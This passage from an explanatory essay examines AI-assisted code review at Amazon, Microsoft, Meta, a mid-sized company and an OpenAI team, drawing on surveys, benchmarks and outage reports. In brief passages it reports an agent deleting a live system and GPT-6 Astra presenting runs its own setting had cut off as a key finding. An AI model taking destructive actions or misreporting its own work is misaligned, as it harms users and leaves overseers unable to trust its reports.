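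AI could still have contributed less directly. According to NDTV, AI let engineers release more code, which strained the usual review process. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's account may not be representative, but unreviewed AI code could cause an outage that no incident report would attribute to AI. Losing people who knew the systems could have had a similar effect. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though many of them were managers' jobs.

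Amazon maintains that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data to check this. Checking it would require knowing what share of all changes AI assists. If AI assisted half of them and was no riskier than people, about two of four incidents should involve it. Amazon counts one, but chance alone would give one or none nearly a third of the time, so a week of outages can't settle the question either way. Amazon could settle much of it by publishing failure rates for changes with and without AI, separately for critical and ordinary systems.

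### New approval rules

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Other outlets repeated this, including The Decoder, under the headline *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

The leaked documents instead describe a 90-day "code safety reset", announced by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shop's infrastructure, for about 335 systems whose failure would directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. NDTV's account mentions no exception for code that people wrote themselves. This may explain the contradiction,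 because Amazon could have tightened its rules for everyone and still truthfully denied having a rule about AI.

Part of the reset enforced practices that Amazon already expected. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that some failures happened because basic safeguards, such as having two people authorise a change, were missing or engineers had bypassed them. After the December disruption, AWS had similarly required a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

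A second reviewer is useful only if both reviewers read the code. Suppose each would independently catch 60% of dangerous changes. Together they would catch 84%, since each would miss 40% and both would miss 16%. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only a fifth of the changes the first missed, together they catch 68%, for up to twice the reviewing time. Senior engineers' time is especially scarce. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI's output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers.

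Amazon planned to rely on people only temporarily. Treadwell called the extra steps "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards, both "deterministic and agentic". Deterministic safeguards apply fixed rules, such as blocking any release without two approvals, while agentic ones use AI to look for problems.

Heavier use of AI addresses none of the known causes of the outages. A newer model might have noticed on 2 March that the wiki page was out of date, but updating the page would have been a more reliable fix. An AI reviewer could have warned about the 5 March change only if it had seen it, and the change skipped the usual review process. A fixed rule that nobody can bypass would have stopped that change. In December, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had attempted it. AI review may catch other defects before they reach customers, but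 it can't replace controls over who or what may change a live system.

Amazon's choice is informative because the company had strong reasons to prefer a solution that used more AI. It sells coding agents, had set a target for their use, and expected to spend $200 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Yet after repeated outages at its online shop, it chose more human approval for its most important systems. This shows what its managers thought was safe at short notice with the tools of March 2026.

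It doesn't show that the extra approval worked. After a week with four severe incidents, the next few weeks would probably have been quieter even if Amazon had changed nothing. The company also introduced several measures together, so a fall in outages wouldn't show which one was responsible. Comparing the 335 critical systems with similar ones outside the reset, before and after March, would be much better evidence, unless engineers held back risky changes until the 90 days were over.

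Amazon has since asked its engineers to use more AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, October 2026) told them that AI would be at the centre of software engineering whatever form the best practices took. The memo calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but adds that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. That correlation has the same weakness as DORA's, because the teams that adopt AI most eagerly may already have been more productive.

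The memo also invites engineers to report where AI doesn't help, calling this "a finding, not a failing". Neely (2026), a consultant, points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the same memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools. An engineer who reports that AI made a system less reliable and stops using it there could end up in that group. If engineers keep such findings to themselves, Amazon will have worse evidence about when more AI causes failures.

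## AI reviewers at a large software company

Engineers can speak more freely about where AI doesn't help when their answers are anonymous. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then ran an anonymous survey that 2,590 others answered. The paper doesn't name the company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the study as an intern there. Microsoft sells AI review through GitHub, so its researchers had no commercial reason to conclude that AI review leaves reviewers overloaded.

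### Who answered

The researchers mostly looked for interviewees with heavy review loads. They first wrote to the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two very large code repositories over the previous six weeks. Later they added several people whose comments showed signs of AI assistance.

The survey covered a broader group. The researchers randomly sampled 50,000 people who had recently commented on the company's code, and emailed 28,130 of them in waves until they had enough answers. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, 9% responded and 6% finished the survey. With so few replies, the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who are fed up with reviewing have more reason to answer, while the busiest reviewers have the least time to do so.

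To keep the survey short, the researchers split it into two branches. About 40% of respondents answered questions about the difficulties of code review and what their teams did about them, and the rest answered questions about using AI for review. The researchers assigned the branches at random, except that the few respondents with no experience of AI review (1%) all got the branch on difficulties. Only people who had worked as developers before AI-written code arrived compared the present with that time, and each saw only some of those questions, so many of the comparisons below come from about 300 answers.

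### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

Of the respondents in the survey's branch on difficulties, 62% agreed that keeping up with reviews had been hard over the past six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Keeping up was harder than before authors used AI for 56% and easier for 22%.

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and four in five of those used it at least half the time. Among respondents in the survey's branch on AI, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse, while 68% thought they had become faster and 11% thought they had become slower.

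Newman and colleagues tested whether people who use AI for review find it easier to keep up, as they should if AI makes reviewing faster. They used four measures: whether respondents had used AI for review, how often they did so, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on pull requests they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four was associated with less difficulty keeping up, or with how much harder it had become. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (r = .16).

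This is a small effect. The figure appears to be a rank-biserial correlation, which compares every user with every non-user to see which of the two has more difficulty. It would be .16 if, for example, the user had more difficulty in 46% of pairs, the non-user had more in 30%, and the two tied in the rest.

Because the survey branched at random, one group judged whether AI made them faster and a different group reported whether they could keep up. The random assignment makes it fair to compare the two groups' averages, but nobody can check whether the people who felt the largest gains in speed were also the least overloaded.

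### Why AI users weren't less overloaded

Newman and colleagues suspect that overload leads people to use AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". A reviewer with 15 hours of reviews a week might start using AI and cut that to 12. In a survey, that reviewer would still report a harder time than a colleague who has 5 hours of reviews and doesn't use AI.

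The answers about change over time complicate this explanation. Keeping up became harder for AI users by at least as much as it did for everyone else, so AI can only have helped them if their workload also grew faster than other people's. This is plausible, since a growing pile of reviews is a good reason to start using AI, but the survey can't confirm it.

Extra work may also absorb the time that AI saves. Among respondents, 60% saw oversized pull requests more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% saw them less often, so a reviewer who finishes early has more code waiting. This explanation fits what happened at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where approvals took longer after coding agents arrived, even though most of the firms had AI review tools. Reviewers also share queues, so when one of them works faster with AI, fewer requests are left for colleagues who don't use it.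 This lightens the load for both, so comparing them shows no benefit.

Reviewing with AI may also feel faster than it is. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

A second METR trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, did not reproduce that slowdown. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is distinguishable from zero.

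The true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

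The first trial is still a good reason to doubt the 68% who felt faster, because its developers misjudged AI's effect by nearly 40 percentage points. But those developers were completing tasks in projects they knew well, while reviewers mostly read other people's code. Reviewers can also go faster by reading less. After relying on AI review, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they hadn't read the code closely enough themselves. Some of the speedup may therefore be real but come from less thorough review.

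Overload is the simplest explanation for why AI users reported slightly more difficulty. But AI may also add to their work, since 28% found its feedback hard or slow to verify at least half the time. The company could test this by giving AI review to a random half of its teams and comparing how long reviews take in each half. It can't expect much from getting more people to use AI review, because nearly everyone there already does.

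### What AI reviewers miss and authors can't explain

The most common complaint about AI review was that it missed important issues, which 54% of respondents said happened at least half the time. Almost as many (53%) found the comments too wordy or complex that often, 42% saw comments that weren't worth making, and 35% saw comments that were inaccurate or incomplete.

AI reviewers often lack information that isn't in the pull request. About a third of respondents (32%) regularly got wrong feedback because the AI lacked project knowledge that nobody had written down, and 28% because it didn't account for code or documentation elsewhere. One interviewee works in a repository with at least 22,000 projects, where an AI tool may never find the one that shows how the team does things. Another said developers had introduced new problems by following AI comments that sounded sensible but made no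 sense.

People miss such problems too. In one case, an AI-written fix solved the reported problem but would also have disrupted how users view their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

Authors have also become less able to help their reviewers. Among respondents, 49% say authors are unable to explain or justify a change when asked more often than before AI, and 26% say this happens less often. One interviewee gets answers like "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another used review comments to coach an author's agent, but the agent never got the change right. Authors also discuss designs less before writing the code, according to 44% of respondents, while 20% disagree. An AI reviewer can comment on the finished code, but by then the author has chosen the design.

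Among respondents, 47% said pull request descriptions that lack needed context have become less common, while 20% said they have become more common. Respondents also reported fewer repeated mistakes and fewer replies that ignored their concerns. The interviewees had described the opposite, perhaps because they reviewed more than most people and some worked with old code that AI handles badly.

Even before AI coding tools, many developers didn't always explain their changes well. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of developers always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. AI can write one in seconds, but a good description doesn't mean that the developer understands the change.

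Houck argues that companies should consider the other uses of code review, such as teaching junior engineers, before automating it. In the survey, 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". However, there was no clear change in how useful people found review for maintaining their understanding of the code.

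### How many defects AI reviewers catch

Developers can't report defects that nobody has noticed, so researchers test AI reviewers on code with known defects. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 defects that developers had eventually fixed in open-source Python projects. They traced each defect to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to AI reviewers.

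The best reviewers, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although the language models that graded the reviews rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged this tool by its comments would think it was working well.

The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so any people who reviewed them had missed the defects or let them through. That makes finding a third of the defects more impressive than it sounds, and suggests that AI reviewers could usefully work alongside people. The AI reviewers might find a larger share of the defects that people also notice. But Pereira and colleagues excluded defects that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code, so the AI reviewers would probably find a smaller share of all defects. GPT-5.2 is also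 no longer a leading model.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how well newer models review code written by agents. They chose 90 patches (small sets of code changes) for Django, a program for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests.

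| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 | $0.008 |

Shen and colleagues calculate that about one in six of the agents' Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. In a batch of 100 such patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 9 of the 17 wrong ones and about 5 of the 83 correct ones. This would reduce the share of wrong patches from 16.7% before the review to 8.8% of those accepted. The review costs 12 cents a patch, but the accepted patches would still need a second look.

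Opus caught only one more wrong patch overall at high effort than at medium. The two smaller models improved more, but even at high effort neither caught more wrong patches than Opus did at medium.

The stricter tests may not be a fair standard, though, because they come from the fix that Django's developers eventually adopted. According to Opus 5.5, which was also one of the three reviewers, the original request may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the 55 wrong patches got wrong, so some of the supposed misses may be reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose product uses an AI reviewer to check code before developers can share it, so the high miss rate doesn't serve their commercial interests.

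AI reviewers do far better on short programs with a written requirement. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models on such programs in Python and Java. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. But the fixes were useful, passing the tests in 93.1% of the reviews that correctly rejected a buggy program.

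Farrag repeated a study by Jin and Chen, which found that asking AI reviewers for explanations and fixes made them reject many more correct programs. Under the original study's scoring, the newer models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs. But many of the programs' labels were wrong. Farrag found real defects in 79 programs whose labels had already passed a check, so some of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections.

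AI reviewers missed 1% of bugs in short programs but 45% of wrong patches in a real project, Django. The Django patches were harder to judge because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that had already passed one set of tests, and because reviewers had to know how Django should behave. A short program with a full description leaves much less to guess. This fits the survey, where developers complained about missing project knowledge.

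AI can also save reviewers time checking warnings from static-analysis programs. Many of these warnings are false alarms, but people have to check them one by one. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, reports that people needed about 3 minutes to check a warning when they had explanations from a language model, instead of about 10.

### When models review their own work

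In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and would gain if companies stopped relying on agents to review their own code.

The self-review is rarely the only check. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms but doesn't find defects the tool missed. Of the respondents, 38% thought review cycles had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, and 25% thought they had sped up. The 68% in the other survey who felt faster could also be right, since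 a reviewer can read each change faster while the changes wait longer.

A model may also miss shortcomings in its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard for employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made in an earlier round of these tests. While running an experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A reviewer who had made the same assumption about the set-up would probably have accepted this conclusion.

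Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research planning, where success is harder to check than in code. A coding agent can run tests, which give it some evidence besides its own judgment. Self-review may therefore work better for code, especially for defects that a test can expose. Tests the agent wrote itself help less, because it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

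Running the same reviewer again may add little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat its high-effort review of 20 patches, it gave the same verdict every time. Two reviewers that each miss 45% of wrong patches would together miss only about 20% if their errors were independent, but still 45% if they always agreed. Twenty repeats are too few to rule out occasional changes, but they suggest the same model with the same instructions would mostly miss the same patches again.

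In the company survey, 55% of respondents had used several AI passes or agents on one pull request, or had seen others do so, and they rated this among the most helpful ways to use AI review. Extra passes could help if each one checks for something different, such as security or speed. But some interviewees said that extra passes sometimes found the same issues again.

AI reviewers can agree on a false finding even when there are many of them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, some assigned to disprove the others' findings, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a weakness. A single practical test showed that the weakness didn't exist. Where a team can run such a test, the result is better evidence than another agent's opinion.

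### The practices developers rated highest

In the branch on AI, the top-rated practice was for authors to run an AI review on their own pull requests before asking a person to look, and 69% of respondents had used it or seen it used. In the branch on difficulties, which asked about team practices more generally, self-review before submission, with AI or by hand, also came first, and 27% of respondents put it among the two most helpful practices. The next most chosen were giving reviewers more context on what the author intended (26%), documenting unwritten knowledge about the code (19%) and having management encourage review (16%).

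Self-review could catch simple mistakes early and make authors look at code they might otherwise send straight from the agent to a colleague. One engineering manager asks everyone on the team to run its review agent before creating a pull request, then asks the AI the same question again to check whether they did. But if a coding agent wrote the change, an author who only passes the AI's comments back to the agent won't understand the change any better. Authors also see their code differently from reviewers, so Newman and colleagues caution that self-review may not be enough to free reviewers for larger design questions.

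These ratings are opinions, and the researchers point out that reported helpfulness doesn't prove a practice works. The ratings also favour common practices, because people could only choose ones they had used or seen. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions ranked low, with 10% of respondents putting them in their top two, but only 12% had encountered them. About five in six of the people who knew such sessions therefore put them in their top two (10 divided by 12), compared with two in three for self-review (27 divided by 41). These shares are rough, and people who had seen only a few practices had fewer to choose from, but the sessions may deserve more attention than their rank suggests.

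A company could test self-review by requiring it in a random half of its teams for a few months. It would have to count the extra hours authors spend as well as the hours reviewers save, and check whether fewer defects reached users. Many companies don't collect the data for such a test. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said they track no code review metrics.

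## Letting AI approve changes without a human reviewer: Meta and a mid-sized company

Meta keeps detailed records of its reviews and failures, and uses them to decide which changes need a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that in one year the amount of code per change grew 106% and the number of changes per developer grew 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to coding agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

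Meta responded with RADAR, a system that merges some low-risk changes without a person reading them and sends the rest to reviewers.

### Which changes can skip review

RADAR first checks where a change came from. Some changes are mechanical edits that an ordinary program makes across the whole codebase, such as renaming a function everywhere. Others come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, which works from prewritten instructions called runbooks. Engineers write the rest, often with AI. The usual limits are:

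| Source of the change | Risk score must be among the | AI reads each change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mechanical edits | no limit | no |
| RACER runbooks with a strong record | safest 50% | yes |
| Other AI tools and runbooks | safest 20% | yes |
| Engineers | safest 5% | yes |

People approve a mechanical edit once, and RADAR then accepts every change it produces. For everything else, the risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, meaning a failure in the live product. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) describes how Meta built it. Meta took a language model already trained on its past code changes and trained it further on examples labelled 1 if the change had caused a severe incident and 0 if it hadn't. The risk score is the probability the model gives to the label 1 when it processes a new change's title, test plan and code. In a test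 on 181,052 later changes, which had led to 305 severe incidents, the 10% of changes with the highest scores accounted for 42% of the incidents, and the highest-scoring half accounted for 88.5%.

Meta first used such scores during code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when teams stop releasing changes because a failure would be especially expensive. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked during one sensitive period in 2024, with minimal effect on the live products.

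Amazon's Prime Video has tested the same idea for its freezes during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes there cause incidents. The model flagged 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If 50 of 1,000 changes were risky, it would flag about 43 and clear about 957, including about 11 that would cause incidents. The incident rate among cleared changes would be less than a quarter of the usual rate, but a freeze would have stopped all 11.

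### A routine change and a risky one

Suppose RACER deletes a function that a program no longer uses, runs the tests and submits the change. RADAR checks the runbook's record over the last 60 days, which must show no incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and enough merged changes to judge by. If the runbook had caused an incident in that period, the same deletion would go to a person. Each runbook also has a daily limit. Fixed rules then exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional review. If the risk score is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of a bug, a security hole or a large structural change, the whole submission goes to a person. This deletion passes and merges after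 a set period in which anyone can still reject it.

Now suppose an engineer rewrites how a busy service delivers messages, and the score puts the change in the riskiest 5%. RADAR won't approve it, and a separate process adds a warning to the review page, highlights the risky lines and brings in a reviewer who knows the code. The engineer can clear the warning by getting that reviewer's approval or by adding a way to switch the new code off quickly. An engineer who does neither can still merge the change but has to give a reason.

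Meta tested this process in a five-week randomised trial, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). The trial split 15,794 high-risk changes between the new process and ordinary review. With the new process, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. This is some of the best evidence for using AI to direct people's attention, because the extra reviewer was assigned at random. However, the trial didn't measure incidents, and risk scores may have fallen partly because authors learned what the model rates as risky.

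Changes between these two extremes get an ordinary human review. RADAR can also let engineers merge their own changes immediately and have someone else read the code afterwards. This keeps a second person informed, but by then any defect is already in the shared code.

### Were the low-risk changes safe anyway?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to about 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

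Adams and colleagues give these rates per change reviewed, although RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If they counted failures only among the merged changes, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. They would still be well below the rates for other changes, at about half for reversals and a thirtieth for incidents.

The bigger problem is the comparison group, which includes all the risky changes that RADAR is designed to reject. In Abreu and colleagues' test on changes from 2023, the safest half caused 11.5% of the severe incidents and the riskiest half caused 88.5%. A change in the safest half was already about one-eighth as likely to cause a severe incident as one in the riskiest half. RADAR's other rules could easily account for the rest of the gap, since they favour edits like deleting unused code and exclude any runbook with a recent incident.

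So the one-fiftieth figure is mostly a result of careful selection, and it isn't evidence that AI reviews code better than people do. But Meta only needs to know that these changes didn't become more dangerous when people stopped reading them. The most relevant evidence is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is reassuring, though the experts already knew how each change had turned out.

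Meta could test whether skipping human review causes more problems by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers as well. If incidents are as rare as the figures suggest, roughly one in 30,000 changes, the trial would need more than a million changes to detect even a doubling of the incident rate. Reversals are more common, so comparing those would give an answer sooner.

Meta has also raised the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't make the system less safe, but they give safety figures only for the whole rollout, not separately for before and after the increase. One part of Meta has gone further and effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes, relying on the AI reviewer. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the reviewer. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), another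 paper on Meta's tools, criticizes existing AI reviewers for focusing too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

### How much reviewing RADAR saves

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submission to closing by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck takes this to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with those that people reviewed, which were probably harder, so some of the difference would exist without RADAR.

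The paper doesn't say how much of reviewers' total effort these changes would have taken, and it could be very little. If RADAR handled 40% of all changes, and a person would have needed 3 minutes to review each of those but 20 minutes for each of the others, it would save only 9% of reviewing time (120 minutes out of 1,320 for every 100 changes). That would offset little of the extra reviewing needed when each developer submits three times as much code. Some of the changes RADAR handles also exist only because an agent wrote them, and in those cases it only spares reviewers work that AI had created.

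Other researchers have found review effort hard to predict from what is known when a change arrives. According to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), this information is good enough for sorting pull requests but shouldn't be used to decide which ones to accept. Meta wouldn't have to predict review effort, because it already records how long reviewers actively look at each change. It could estimate how much reviewer time RADAR saves from the time people spent on similar changes before RADAR.

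### The company that doubled its pull requests

The mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests changed its reviewing far more broadly than Meta did. A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of how much each developer used Cursor and Claude Code. The company sets no limit on AI spending and has many new projects, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

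The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. When He and colleagues compared AI users with their coworkers in the same months, they linked AI use to a rise in output to about 1.46 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so it might have come from better models, AI review or something unrelated to AI.

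The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the researchers couldn't measure what the extra code achieved. They also found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after any of three new Claude models came out, but few people still worked without AI by then, so this is a weak test of whether newer tools help.

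At the company, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. Newman and colleagues say that AI review largely replaced human review, which is a bit too strong. The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the percentages alone don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that the percentages refer to the same period.

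| What people did | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that went through without any human review rose ninefold, and approvals without comment nearly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

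### A recovery that came from skipping the queue

He and his colleagues tracked how long the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took from first commit to merging. The minimum time for this group rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell in early 2026. A manager watching only this number would see what looks like DORA's J-curve and think the company had got through the difficult period.

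For pull requests that received written comments from a person, however, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received such comments, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically after an AI review. The target for merged pull requests did not reflect any of these changes.

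It is less clear whether the unread code was worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, but bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Developers may have been repairing new AI-written code, or they may finally have had time for old bugs. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker to settle this, but they found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written pull request than after merging other pull requests. Developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

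This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. It doesn't rule out a slow decline, because the check covers only fixes by the same author in the same project, and the study has no data on outages or on how hard the code is to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a defect before anyone can fix it or reverse the change, and noticing it may take longer when nobody has read the code.

### What is lost when nobody reads a change

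Organizations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The Debian project, which makes a widely used free operating system, requires a human to review every pull request.

When AI approves changes, teams lose some shared knowledge of the code. Most reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied came from people who already knew the code, and many of them presumably learned it partly by reviewing. If AI approves the easy changes, newcomers lose the reviews that are best for learning. The loss is tiny for a deleted function or a corrected comment, but it could be serious for a new feature, especially if the author only prompted an agent to write it. Adams and colleagues write that the trade-off has been favourable at Meta so far, based on a network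 analysis that their paper doesn't include.

A human reviewer also shares responsibility for the decision to release a change. Meta keeps some of that accountability by accepting an engineer's change without human review only if the engineer belongs to an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns dealing with failures. Someone therefore has to answer for the code if it breaks, but no second person has agreed to release it.

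Defenders of AI approval reply that much human review was already a formality. At the mid-sized company, more than half of the human reviews had no written comment even before the target, though a reviewer can read carefully without commenting. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, suggests that reviewers also become less careful. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval rates for people's pull requests in those projects fell. The researchers think that the reviewers were approving out of habit as their workload grew, though some may have learned which agents to trust.

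AI reviewers have also improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers had later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from a best result of 47.7% five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that developers discovered only afterwards. A project that replaced its human reviewers with this tool would therefore miss about a fifth of the bugs they used to catch, but find nearly two-thirds of those they missed.

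Based on those numbers, an AI reviewer could well catch more bugs than a tired person who approves everything. But the results were much worse on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often depended on knowing the rest of the project. The tools also did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work. A comment doesn't block a merge by itself, so if no other person looks at the pull request, either the author has to take the AI's warning seriously or the system has to block the merge, as RADAR does.

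Cursory human review is therefore a good reason to stop asking people to approve harmless changes, where their approval adds almost nothing, but not to stop reading the others. Meta's approach makes that distinction, and its trial with risky changes shows that people engage more when a system points them to the right code. The mid-sized company shows that lightening the review load doesn't automatically lead to more careful reading. AI was reviewing most of its pull requests and nearly a third had no human reviewer, yet the typical reviewer commented on about three a month, the same as before, and silently approved about twice as many.

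## A team at OpenAI that used agents to clean up after agents

The mid-sized company and Meta added agents to code that people had been writing for years. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a small team at OpenAI that started with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and decided that no person would write any of the product, a desktop app with an AI agent for office work. Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. After five months, the team had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

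The average pull request contained about 670 lines (1,000,000 divided by 1,500). Each engineer merged 3.5 a day, so reviewing them all would have meant reading more than 2,300 lines daily. The team made human review optional and left nearly all review to agents.

### When a day of cleaning each week wasn't enough

Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. If one agent wrote its own date-formatting function instead of using the shared one, later agents might copy the duplicate. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep up because adding agents produced more code without giving the engineers more time to clean it up.

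The team began by writing down what it kept correcting. One of its "golden principles" is to use shared helper code instead of writing new versions, and another is to check the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. The team first put all its guidance in one long instruction file, but this took up space Codex needed for the task and quickly went out of date. Codex now gets a file of about 100 lines that lists which documents to read for each kind of work.

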